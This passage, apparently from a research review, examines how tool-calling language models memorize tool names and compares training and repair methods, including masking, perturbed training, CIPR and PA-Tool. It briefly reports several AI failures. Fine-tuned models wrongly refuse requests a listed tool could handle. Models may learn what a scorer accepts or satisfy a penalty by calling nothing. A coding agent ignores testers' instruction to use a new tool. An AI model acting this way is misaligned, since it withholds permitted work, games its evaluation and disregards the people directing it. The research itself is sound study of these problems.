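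Agent-FLAN (2024), an early attempt, was based on the view that recordings of agents teach format-following and reasoning together, so it separated the two in the training data. It also added examples that discourage a model from inventing actions, according to *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026). The Llama 3 model that Fu and colleagues trained on Agent-FLAN's data was still sensitive to wording, losing 15 to 46 points when they reworded the descriptions of its household actions.

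### Hiding names in a third of the examples

Lin and colleagues used a method called function masking to make their Hammer models rely less on names:

1. Before each pass through the training data, the program selects a third of the examples and leaves the rest alone.
2. In a selected example, it replaces every function name on the list with a random string of about 5 to 15 letters and digits.
3. It does the same to the argument names.
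4. It replaces default values with random ones and writes them into the argument descriptions.
5. It rewrites the recorded call to use the new names.

Masking might rename the weather tool `qT7bXw2k` and its `location` parameter `Zr4mPa`, and the model would have to output those strings. This happens only in training, so a trained Hammer model receives the names the developer chose.

Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 examples in which they removed the right function from the list, so the correct answer was to call nothing. The table compares Hammer with the same starting models trained only on the public data with its original names. Each score is an average over five tests that measure exact matches in function names and arguments.

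| Starting model | Before tool training | Original names | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.8 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.7 | 64.7 | 66.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. Hammer's two changes, masking and extra examples, together add only 1.5 to 2.4 points. The extra examples probably don't explain that gain. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with them refused 35 requests that a listed function could have handled, while the version trained without them refused none. In a separate experiment, a larger share of these examples improved refusals but made calls less accurate. If the extra examples slightly hurt ordinary calls, masking may have contributed more than the table shows.

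Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for one pass on Seal-Tools, a collection of tool-use tasks, varying only the share of masked examples. More masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, a collection the model hadn't trained on. The memorization account predicts this trade-off, because memorized names help only when the same names appear again.

They also replaced names with random strings at test time. The table gives the number of correct calls on 294 Seal-Tools requests.

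| Names replaced | Hammer | xLAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 187 |
| Function names | 213 | 174 |
| Argument names | 213 | 148 |
| Both | 212 | 133 |

Hammer kept 93% of its correct calls when random strings replaced both function and argument names, and xLAM kept 71%. This comparison is limited evidence, because Hammer was trained on random strings and xLAM started from a different model. xLAM made 13 fewer correct calls without the original function names and 39 fewer without the original argument names. An increase in wrongful refusals accounts for 24 of those 39, so unfamiliar argument names mostly led xLAM to respond that no tool was suitable. Experiments that change only the tool's name would miss this effect.

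Masking can slightly lower scores when documentation is poor. On Tool-Alpaca, where some functions have very short descriptions, the smallest Hammer scored 53.5, while the same model trained with original names scored 53.8. When a description contains little information, the name may be the best information available, and a model trained to ignore it would do worse.

Models may also learn more when tool names are replaced with random strings than with synonyms. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a simulated office assistant with 18 tools, where the model had to ask for confirmation before it deleted an event or sent an email. The untuned model skipped the confirmation 94 times in 498 tasks, while a fine-tuned version never did. On an online shop with unfamiliar tools, the fine-tuned model lost much of this habit, which Kovalenko and Redchych think it had tied to tool names. They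 then trained another version, using two sets of synonyms for the tool names in a third of the office recordings and stating in each tool description whether the tool's effect could be undone. Confirmation on the unfamiliar tools improved only a little. With two sets of synonyms, the model may simply have memorized three names for each tool.

### Adding faults to recorded examples

Lv and colleagues, who built the Beijing place-lookup tests, call their remedy Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning. It keeps ordinary supervised training but changes part of the data:

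D_new = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α G(D_clean)

D_clean is the set of original recordings, G is a program that alters them, and α is the share of altered recordings. With the default α of 0.3, 70% of the mixture is clean. The alterations have three components:

- **Feedback.** The program inserts an unexpected result into a successful recording, such as a notice that a tool is out of date, followed by the action that deals with it. The rest of the recording then continues.
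- **Refusal.** A necessary tool fails, no alternative exists, and the recording ends with the model declining to answer.
- **Names and documentation.** Another model rewrites tool names and their documentation with synonyms and added noise.

Lv and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all three components and with each one alone. They tested each resulting model on four of their hardest changes, including the forbidden-tool test, in which a familiar ticket-price tool stays on the list but its description says not to use it for prices. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of original accuracy lost, and the last shows how often the model correctly declined.

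| Training, 800 steps | Forbidden tool | Redirected to another tool | Reversed order of tools | Declined after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Clean recordings | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three components | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6 |
| Feedback only | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Refusal only | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2 |
| Names and documentation only | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1 |

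Changing only the names and documentation cut the forbidden-tool loss from 50.4% to 14.9%, which is about half the untuned model's loss. This fits the memorization account well, because the model has to ignore a familiar name that is still on the list. But since the documentation changed too, the improvement can't be credited to the names alone.

That account explains the other two components less well. Neither targets the names, yet feedback alone reduced the forbidden-tool loss to 30.1% and refusal alone reduced it to 38.9%. Perhaps clean recordings taught the model to continue with its plan regardless of the text it was given, and any recording that interrupts the plan weakens that habit. If so, part of what looks like memorizing a name is a more general failure to react to new information.

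The ratio α matters less than the components. The model lost 6.9% on the forbidden-tool test with α at 0.2 and 5.3% with α at 0.4. Lv and colleagues suggest that too many altered recordings weaken what the model learns from the unaltered ones, although the difference of about one point between 0.3 and 0.4 could also be due to chance.

The retrained model's apparent 28.6% gain on the forbidden-tool test at 200 steps is more likely relative to the ordinary model's score on the unchanged tools at that step, which was unusually low. It would be strange for the retrained model to gain that much over its own unchanged score. If the ordinary model is the reference, the retrained model answered about 84% of the altered requests correctly at 200 steps and 79% at 800, compared with 41% for ordinary training at 800. The figures would then show a large improvement, but they wouldn't give the retrained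 model's own robustness gap.

### Randomizing the interface in reinforcement learning

Robotics researchers often use domain randomization, which means training a robot in many versions of a simulator, with different friction or lighting, so that the real world looks like one more version. Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to tool calling in ToolRL-DR. They kept the ToolRL code and settings but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones, spread over 16 kinds of change, including typos, reworded documentation, duplicate tools and misleading claims about cost or speed. These changes came from the first three of their four groups of interface change. They left out the fourth, runtime errors, because a fixed training example can't respond to what the model does.

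One version of Qwen2.5-3B was trained only on altered examples and another on an equal mix of clean and altered ones. The table gives accuracy on the unchanged tasks, then the robustness gap for each group of changes.

| | ToolRL | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged tasks | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Typos and rewording | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Extra tools | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
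| Misleading metadata | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Runtime errors | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

The metadata gap fell by 11.9 points with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But this model had trained on the same kinds of metadata change it was tested on, including the two abbreviated-name tests in which the scorer rejects a usable tool. On those two tests, it could have learned which tools the scorer accepts without getting better at using the metadata.

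To check how much of the gain depended on seeing such examples, Zhou and colleagues trained two more versions on equal amounts of altered data. ToolRL answered 18.8% of the misleading-metadata requests correctly. A version trained only on typos, rewording and extra tools reached 23.0%, and one that also trained on misleading metadata reached 30.3%. So a little over a third of the improvement carried over from other kinds of change, and the rest required training on misleading metadata. For the version without that training, the gap in accuracy between unchanged tasks and misleading-metadata requests overstates the benefit. The gap fell by 6.2 points, but 2 of those points came from lower accuracy on the unchanged tasks.

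Practice didn't help the model handle extra tools, most of which share the correct tool's name. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model with 3 billion parameters lacks the capacity to tell them apart. That explanation is doubtful, because Tajdini and colleagues trained the same base model with the same recipe and found that similar duplicates lowered its score by only 1 or 2 points. They used different requests and a corrected scorer, so the 14-point gap that remained after practice may come partly from the tasks or the scoring. The gap is also weak evidence about memorized names, since a name can't help a model choose between two tools that share it.

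The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising. Zhou and colleagues found that ToolRL failed by making no second call in 380 cases, compared with about 240 for ToolRL-DR, the version trained on altered examples. Wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462. They conclude that the model had become more persistent, which is useful after a timeout but doesn't require any better understanding of the tool. The improvement also partly reversed a decline caused by ordinary ToolRL, which had widened Qwen2.5-3B's gap on these errors from 23.7 points before any tool training to 31.5. After ToolRL-DR, the gap was almost the same as before tool training.

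### Asking for the same choice under two interfaces

ToolRL-DR scores each altered example separately, so a model can earn full reward on all of them by learning a different rule for each, just as it can memorize several call formats. Tajdini and colleagues therefore added a penalty that applies when the model chooses differently across two interfaces that offer the same tools, a method they call Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR).

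The first step replaces every tool and argument name with a canonical name, an identifier that carries no information about the task. `get_weather(location, units)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, and the program makes the same substitution wherever those names appear in the conversation or the recorded call. Descriptions and argument values don't change. After training, a program called an adapter translates each incoming tool list into canonical names and translates the model's call back. Hammer has no such adapter, so it still receives developers' names after training.

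Neutral names leave other cues in place. If the right tool often comes first, the model can learn to pick `function_01`. The second step therefore builds an altered copy of each training interface:

| Step | Example with the weather tool |
|---|---|
| Add a degraded twin of every tool | A copy of the weather lookup says that it is deprecated or slower, or takes an unrelated argument in place of the city |
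| Assign new identifiers | The original becomes `function_42` and its twin `function_73` |
| Reorder | The tools and their arguments appear in a new order |

The program maps `function_01` and `function_42` to the same tool, so it can compare the model's choices between the two interfaces without new labels.

### Measuring the disagreement

At each point where the model could call a tool, Tajdini and colleagues calculate a probability for every listed tool and for calling nothing. A tool's probability is the chance that the model begins a call, multiplied by that tool's share of the probability among the listed names. They then compare the two interfaces using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

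D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here q comes from the canonical interface, p from the other, and the sum runs over the possible choices. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal.

Suppose the canonical interface offers the weather tool and an air-quality tool. The model gives the weather tool a probability of 0.90, the air-quality tool 0.08 and no call 0.02. When only the identifiers change, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The divergence is

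0.60 ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.08) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.32

Training lowers this number by moving the second set of probabilities towards the first, which stays fixed.

CIPR uses the divergence in two terms. The rescoring term takes one response, changes the tool names throughout its prompt, reasoning and calls, and averages the divergence over the n decisions in it:

KL_rescore = (1/n) Σₜ D(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

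Only the names in the response change, so the model doesn't have to generate a new response. This works when tools are renamed, because the old reasoning is still valid. It wouldn't be appropriate if a near-duplicate tool had been added to the list, because the model should then reason about the new option.

The rollout term handles that case. The model writes a group of G responses under each interface (four in these experiments), and the program compares the average probabilities of the two groups:

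KL_rollout = D(p̄ ‖ q̄)

A twin doesn't exist in the canonical interface, so its probability there is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Tajdini and colleagues replace the zero with a tiny constant, which makes the penalty for choosing a degraded twin severe. With a constant of 10⁻¹², moving a probability of 0.10 from the weather tool to its twin in the example above gives a divergence of about 2.4, over seven times the divergence from the earlier, much larger shift.

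The complete training loss is

L = L_task + λ₁ KL_rescore + λ₂ KL_rollout

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. The task loss remains necessary because a model that made the same wrong choice under both interfaces would have a divergence of zero.

### Results for two base models

Tajdini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B and tested them on 2,501 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. They adapted 13 kinds of change from AgentRobustBench. In the cost and speed tests, a worse copy has the tool's original name, and the correct tool has a new one, such as the original name followed by `_1`. The explicit version asks for a cheap or fast option. The implicit version only asks the model to describe the tools before it acts.

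"Varied interfaces" in the table means training on the altered copies without the two KL terms. The gap is the original accuracy minus the average of the three changed scores.

| Training | Names shown | Original | Typos and distractors | Explicit cost or speed | Implicit cost or speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | | | | |
| None | Original | 63.7 | 59.9 | 24.2 | 17.7 | 29.8 |
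| None | Canonical | 61.5 | 59.3 | 41.9 | 28.5 | 18.3 |
| ToolRL | Original | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 32.7 |
| ToolRL | Canonical | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 | 21.2 |
| Varied interfaces | Canonical | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 19.8 |
| CIPR | Canonical | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 | 18.8 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | | | | |
| None | Original | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 55.3 | 10.2 |
| None | Canonical | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 8.3 |
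| ToolRL | Original | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 8.4 |
| ToolRL | Canonical | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 52.3 | 11.1 |
| Varied interfaces | Canonical | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 | 5.1 |
| CIPR | Canonical | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 | 4.2 |

Ordinary ToolRL training widened the gap from 29.8 to 32.7 points on the smaller model and narrowed it from 10.2 to 8.4 on the larger one. Tajdini and colleagues say the gap widened because the smaller model had learned to follow the familiar name, which now belonged to the worse tool. The scores support this only weakly, because the smaller model became more accurate on every kind of change, and the share of accuracy it kept rose slightly, from 53% to 55%. Its gap widened because its original accuracy rose by more points.

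Most of Qwen2.5-3B's reliance on names was there before ToolRL training. Showing the model canonical names raised its average on the changed interfaces by 9.3 points before that training and by 8.9 points after it. Training on varied interfaces then added 4.7 points, and the new objective's KL terms added 1.9. On the ToolRL version of Qwen3.5-4B, canonical names alone lowered the average by 3.0 points, varied training raised it by 6.3, and the KL terms added 1.0. The KL terms therefore had the smallest effect on both models, though each configuration had only one training run.

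Nearly all of the larger model's improvement comes from the implicit tests. When the user explicitly asked for a cheap or fast tool, even its untrained version scored 83.1, about one point below its original accuracy. In the implicit tests, the user expresses no preference, so calling the more expensive copy wastes money but still does what the user asked.

Tajdini and colleagues treat both cost and speed as held-out changes. This is questionable for speed, because some degraded twins in training are described as slower, and choosing one counts as a mistake. On the smaller model's implicit tests, CIPR scored 14 points higher than ToolRL with canonical names when the copies differed in speed, but less than 4 points higher when they differed in cost. For the larger model, the gains were about 22 points for speed and 19 for cost, so its improvement on cost is better evidence that what it learned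 in training applied to a new kind of change.

The twins improved accuracy more than any other part of the altered interface. Removing them lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the explicit tests from 53.6% to 48.1%. When Tajdini and colleagues replaced both the twins and the reordering with a single added tool, a costlier copy of the right one, accuracy fell to 43.7%. The model had learned to favor whichever of the two came first. It answered 70.8% of the requests correctly when the right tool came first and 16.5% when the copy did. Hiding the names had not made the model use the costs, because choosing by position still worked in training.

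The penalty covers only the choice of tool, not the arguments. On the implicit tests, Qwen3.5-4B called the worse copy far less often with CIPR than with ToolRL, but when it chose the right tool, it got the arguments wrong about 12% of the time with either method. With CIPR, it also slightly more often failed to call any tool. A model can partly satisfy the penalty by calling nothing under both interfaces.

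Neutral names seem to lower scores on longer tasks. Tajdini and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B on conversations with simulated airline and retail customers. On unchanged retail tasks, it scored 57.3 with CIPR and 66.7 with ToolRL and the original names. ToolRL also scored higher under every group of changes in both domains, although the margins of error are wide. CIPR had the smallest gap between unchanged and changed tasks, but mainly because it started lower. A meaningful name may help a model keep track of which tool it needs over many turns.

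### Retraining AgentLM on the shopping site

Tajdini and colleagues also applied CIPR to AgentLM-7B, whose WebShop score had collapsed under synonyms. Because the model could already shop, they trained a copy to match its choices when the actions had canonical names, and used the rescoring term to keep those choices the same under other neutral names. This training needed no new attempts at the tasks.

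| Names of the two actions | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| `search` and `click` | 78.9 | – |
| Canonical | 75.7 | 81.0 |
| `find` and `press` | 5.5 | 76.0 |
| `search` and `click` exchanged | 0 | 0 |

Retraining removed almost all of the performance loss caused by synonyms, even though the retraining data used only neutral names. For this model and this change, the original collapse must therefore have come from the names, not from an inability to do the shopping tasks.

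But the released model scored 75.7 with canonical names before any retraining, so it didn't need `search` and `click` to do the task. It failed when other English verbs replaced them. Gemma 3 4B showed a milder version of this pattern in Gu and colleagues' tests. The result is harder to reconcile with their larger AgentLM model, which scored only 3.1 with symbols on the same site. The two groups used different identifiers and model sizes, and the wording around the names may also matter.

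Swapping the two names, so that `search` clicks and `click` searches, reduced both versions to zero. The retrained copy's zero shows that it still relied on meaningful names when given them. Either a memorized habit or an ordinary understanding of English would cause this failure, so the result doesn't show where that reliance came from.

### When the original names stay visible

In another test on Qwen2.5-3B, which shows how much the adapter contributes, Tajdini and colleagues compared canonical and original names on the explicit cost and speed requests. They always listed the right tool before its worse copy.

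| Training | Original names | Canonical names |
|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | 29.6% | 59.7% |
| CIPR | 28.7% | 60.5% |

With the original names visible, the CIPR model was no better than the ToolRL one. Both scored below the roughly 37% expected from choosing at random between the right tool and its copy, so both were following the misleading name. CIPR training made the model better at choosing when names were uninformative, but didn't teach it to distrust a wrong name. This fits the training data, where canonical names are never misleading, so no example gave the model a reason to prefer a description over a name that contradicted it.

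This reliance also doesn't come from memorizing the training tools, since the test requests came from a different collection, the Berkeley leaderboard, and the model had the same weakness before fine-tuning. A name without a suffix probably looks like the normal choice. A developer who controls the software around the model can hide the name with an adapter, but the improvement disappears if someone deploys the model without the adapter.

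The larger model seems to have learned somewhat more. On RoTBench's corrupted tools with their names left visible, Qwen3.5-4B scored 28.4% after ToolRL, 43.3% after CIPR and 45.6% after training on varied interfaces without the KL terms. Qwen2.5-3B scored between 33% and 34% with each of the three methods. However, many of RoTBench's names are misspelled or meaningless, which gives a model less reason to choose the wrong tool than plausible names would.

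Lv and colleagues' model did learn to overrule a plausible name. Its performance fell only slightly on the forbidden-tool test, even though the old name was still on the list and no adapter hid it. Its training mixed ordinary names with rewritten names and documentation, so it had practised with meaningful names. Its test was also easier in one respect, because the description explicitly ruled out the familiar tool, while the cost test required the model to compare two prices. Adding examples with real but misleading names to CIPR's training would help show which of these differences matters.

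## Interface changes after deployment and repairs without retraining

Researchers designed all the interface changes described so far, including some that no developer would make, such as writing names backwards. How far the results apply in practice depends on which changes developers actually make. It also depends on whether software around the model can handle those changes, since many developers can't retrain the model they use.

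### What developers change

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their synthetic changes (stale examples in descriptions, altered arguments and distractor tools) with 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, dated 2022 to 2026. Six entries matched the synthetic changes to documentation or arguments. Three resembled added distractors, because the company had added or merged neighbouring tools. The other two were larger redesigns that the tests don't cover. The 11 entries show that such changes happen, but they are too few to show how often. The people who judged the matches had also designed the synthetic changes.

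Larger counts come from *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), which compared successive releases of 39 public tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, 604 in all.

| Change between two releases | Count |
|---|---|
| Only a tool's description or title changed | 807 |
| The argument schema changed, but every old call stayed valid | 580 |
| The argument schema changed, and some old calls may fail | 617 |
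| A new tool appeared | 907 |

Of the 2,004 changes to existing tools, 69% would have left a model's old calls valid. A model that has memorized an interface may therefore handle ordinary updates better than renaming tests suggest. But the count covers only tools present in both releases, so it probably leaves out renamed tools, which would appear as new ones. The servers are also popular packages rather than a random sample.

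*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%. The most common changes included new descriptions, new tools and new optional arguments. The paper's list of 18 patterns has no separate entry for renaming, so neither study shows how common it is.

They then had a model make realistic changes to 123 servers and tested 12 general models on 201 tasks. Another model graded the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools lowered scores the most, by about one point, while removing tools made little difference.

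New descriptions also lowered scores, by about 0.8 points. In one task, a model had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted a station's name or code, and the model got every train between the two cities. The new description added that another tool could look up the codes. The model used that tool, then searched between only one pair of stations and missed the other trains. Across the benchmark, these general models made about a third more planning and reasoning errors, but they didn't make significantly more invalid calls or wrong choices of tool.

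Liu and colleagues also tested 50 historical versions of real servers, where GPT-5.4 scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current versions. The model therefore did better after the developers' updates, although they present the result as confirmation that real changes hurt performance. The tasks may need features that the older versions lacked.

### Failures in deployed systems

Renaming a tool can break an agent before the model is involved. GitLab's *MCP server*, an entry in the company's public issue tracker, describes one such failure after GitLab renamed its tool `gitlab_search` to `search`. Calls that used the old name still worked because GitLab kept it as an alias. But the software that assembles a saved agent's tools checked the saved names against the new names only, so agents saved before the rename lost the tool without any error message. An observer could mistake this for a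 brittle model, although the model was never given the tool.

GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide* warns that configurations with an old tool name would normally produce errors, and tells developers to add each old name to a table of aliases. Mapping old names to new ones is enough when a tool is renamed, but when several tools are merged, an alias would also have to supply the argument that selects the old tool's function. For example, GitHub (2025) replaced six tools for reading pull requests with `pull_request_read`, so a call to `get_pull_request_diff` became a call to the new tool with the argument `method` set to `get_diff`.

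A change can also reverse the effect of a call that stays valid. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied GitHub's `create_repository` tool. If a call omits the `private` field, version 1.4 of the server creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. A model that reads the 1.4 definition can correctly omit the field to create a private repository, but if an operator returns to 1.3 before the call runs, the repository will be public. Kim and Kang reproduced this with the real releases, using a recorder in place of GitHub's live service. Reading the documentation more carefully would not have helped the model, because the documentation was accurate when the model wrote the call.

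The model was at fault in a case Microsoft describes in *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026). Microsoft was preparing a new command-line tool for SharePoint projects, but a coding agent wrote the old command from memory. When testers told it to use the new tool, it treated the instruction as imprecise and used the old one anyway. Microsoft attributes this to ten years of public tutorials and gives no failure rates. The failure resembles an interface shortcut, but the agent had no documentation for the new tool in its prompt, whereas a tool caller normally does.

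None of these cases documents a failure of a narrowly trained tool caller in use.

### Checking a call and repairing it

SchemaShield-Lite, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues built, tries to repair a call after the interface has changed. It leaves the model's weights alone and works in five steps:

1. The model reads the changed interface and writes a call.
2. A program called a validator checks the tool's name, the required arguments and the structure of the call. If the call passes, it goes ahead unaltered.
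3. If the call fails, the validator lists the faults. For the weather tool, it might report that the required argument `place` is missing.
4. If the call has no tool name, the model chooses again from the visible tools.
5. The model receives the conversation, the faulty call, the list of faults and a short summary of the chosen tool, and writes one corrected call. Where the hosting service allows it, the software forces the model to use that tool.

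The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a general model. Repair raised its accuracy with the changed interface from 71.7% to 81.3% on 300 requests from DICE-BENCH, a set of conversations between several people. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, where the interface changes were harsher. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared repair with two simpler methods in separate runs, to check whether a second attempt alone would have done as well.

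| After the interface changed | DICE-BENCH | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 71.3 | 59.0 |
| Same prompt again | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Told that the call was invalid, with a list of tool names | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3 | 79.5 |

The specific list of faults therefore seems to matter much more than the extra attempt. However, some of the gain comes from requests that the model had already failed before the interface changed. In the main runs, these made up 10 of the 29 DICE-BENCH calls that repair fixed and 12 of the 45 Berkeley calls. Among the requests that the change broke, repair recovered 19 of 22 on DICE-BENCH and 33 of 45 on Berkeley.

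Repair broke no correct calls in either test, mostly because the software is designed to leave calls that pass validation unchanged.

Repair used 33% more tokens on DICE-BENCH and 47% more on the Berkeley requests. In a timed run, each repair took 13 seconds, and 27% of requests needed one, so the average delay was about 3.5 seconds per request.

On DICE-BENCH, adding a distractor tool lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, stale descriptions by 1.3 and altered arguments by 0.7. All three together lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that developers should watch a growing list of tools more closely than small edits. But every original request in this set came with only one tool, so the model had to choose between tools only when the distractor was added. Going from 20 tools to 21 might lower accuracy much less.

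The model also seldom made a valid call to the distractor. Of the 22 DICE-BENCH calls that the combined changes broke, 20 were invalid or incomplete, which explains why repair worked so well. A validator can't catch a well-formed call to the wrong tool. If a user asks about the weather and the model calls `get_air_quality` with the right city, the call passes. About a fifth of all wrong calls after the changes passed validation, counting those for requests the model had also failed before the changes.

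That share would probably be higher on ToolRobustBench, where Zheng and colleagues traced most interface failures to models choosing the wrong tool. The model may also not notice such an error later. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

Repair helped some other general models more than others. On the Berkeley requests, it raised a larger Qwen model from 63.5% to 84.5% but Llama 4 Scout only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Llama often left out the tool's name, and 43 of its calls never reached the repair step. GPT-4o mini lost only 2.5 points to the interface changes, so there was little for repair to recover.

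A narrowly trained model could be harder to repair. The validator would reject an old name such as `click`, but step 5 relies on the model to act on the error. Gu and colleagues' trained models often repeated the old name after an error. Forcing the tool choice might solve this, since the model would no longer have to write the name.

### Giving a small model the names it prefers

PA-Tool, the renaming method from *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, works before the model writes a call. To choose a new name for each tool and argument, the software shows the model a description, asks it for a name 32 times with some randomness, and gives each suggestion a score called peakedness:

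peakedness of sᵢ = number of other suggestions sⱼ with d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ

Here d is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. If the longest has 15 characters, names within three edits of each other count as similar. The method picks the name with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the name closest to the one the model gives without randomness. It renamed `DietTool` to `diet_insights`. A table then translates the model's calls back to the original names.

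The idea is that a model will repeatedly suggest similar names if it often saw that kind of name in training. In a test of this idea, peakedness rose as four models were trained on tool documentation.

They tested the method on MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools from a list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, with each of five sets of tool names.

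| Source of the names | Similar tools | User scenarios | No suitable tool | Several tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers | 61.5 | 73.9 | 53.5 | 78.7 |
| Two human annotators | 69.3 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 86.5 |
| The model's most frequent suggestion | 68.8 | 79.3 | 66.4 | 85.7 |
| PA-Tool | 70.4 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 88.3 |
| PA-Tool, using Qwen2.5-7B's suggestions | 69.6 | 77.4 | 54.1 | 83.1 |

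PA-Tool improved on the original names by 6 to 12.5 points, but the human names did almost as well. Taking the most common suggestion also worked almost as well, which suggests that the peakedness score adds little. Much of the gain probably comes from replacing poor names. For example, PA-Tool renamed MetaTool's `Figlet`, which turns text into ASCII lettering, to `ascii_converter`. Names that Qwen suggested also helped Llama, except when no tool was suitable, so the two models seem to share many naming conventions.

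Another model sorted Llama's mistakes into three types. With PA-Tool's names, calls to plausible but nonexistent tools fell by 80%, confusion between similar tools by 24%, and choices of unrelated tools by 19%. The benefit was much smaller in longer tasks. In simulated conversations with shop customers, calls to nonexistent tools fell only from 115 to 98, and the share of completed tasks rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

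Software can also prevent invented names by allowing the model to write only names on the tool list. On RoTBench's undamaged tools, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool-selection accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1%, while PA-Tool reached 55.2%. But the restriction can make a model call a tool when it should refuse. When no tool was suitable, Qwen2.5-3B recognized this 83.6% of the time without the restriction and 60.9% with it.

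### Renaming tools after fine-tuning

The researchers also fine-tuned three models on about 2,500 MetaTool examples and then used PA-Tool to rename the 199 tools, so the experiment also tests how fine-tuned models handle new names. If the models had mainly memorized the original names, their scores should have fallen. Across the three models and four kinds of MetaTool question, accuracy instead rose in nine of the 12 comparisons and fell in two, by no more than 2.5 points. This fits the argument that memorizing names helps less when the collection has many tools and few examples of each. It also means that renaming tools can help a fine-tuned model if the new names are clearer.

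Fine-tuning seemed to reduce the benefit of better names on unfamiliar tools. On RoTBench, PA-Tool added 10.5 points to Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning, 4.7 after, and 2.8 after fine-tuning on twice as much data. RoTBench is small, so this trend is uncertain.

The same researchers tested four general models with no tool fine-tuning on RoTBench's damaged interfaces. When the names were reversed or random, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in choosing a tool fell from 58.1% to 31.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 49.5% to 28.1%. Both lost about twice as many points as the fine-tuned ToolLLaMA did on the same RoTBench level in Ye and colleagues' study, although the two studies may have used different prompts.

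Shuffling the names so that they pointed to the wrong tools did less damage than replacing them with meaningless ones, and left Llama at 48.6%. If the models had used names only for their meaning, shuffling should have done more damage, so part of the difficulty must come from reading or copying unusual strings. A fine-tuned model that fails on `function_01` is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than one that prefers an old name to an equally natural synonym.

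### Choosing between the two repairs

| | SchemaShield-Lite | PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After an invalid call | Before the first call |
| What it needs | The current schema and a model that responds to error messages | Accurate descriptions and a table that translates names |
| What it costs | About a third to a half more tokens in the tests | 8 to 16 seconds per set of tools, once |
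| What it leaves | Valid calls to the wrong tool or with wrong values | Format errors, most wrong choices between similar tools, and changes to what a tool does |

PA-Tool can also shield a model from later renames. If a developer changes `get_weather` to `lookup_weather` and keeps the description, the software can keep showing the model the same name, as an adapter with canonical names would. For a narrowly trained model, the safest name to show may be the one from its training. The translation table needs maintenance, though, and problems like GitLab's missing search tool can occur when one part of a system doesn't use it.

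The two methods could be combined, since one reduces bad calls and the other repairs some of those that remain. Neither would have kept the repository from being public in Kim and Kang's test, where the name was right and the call was valid. A call that included `private: true` kept the repository private under both versions. A scorer that marks explicit default values as wrong would penalize that safer call.
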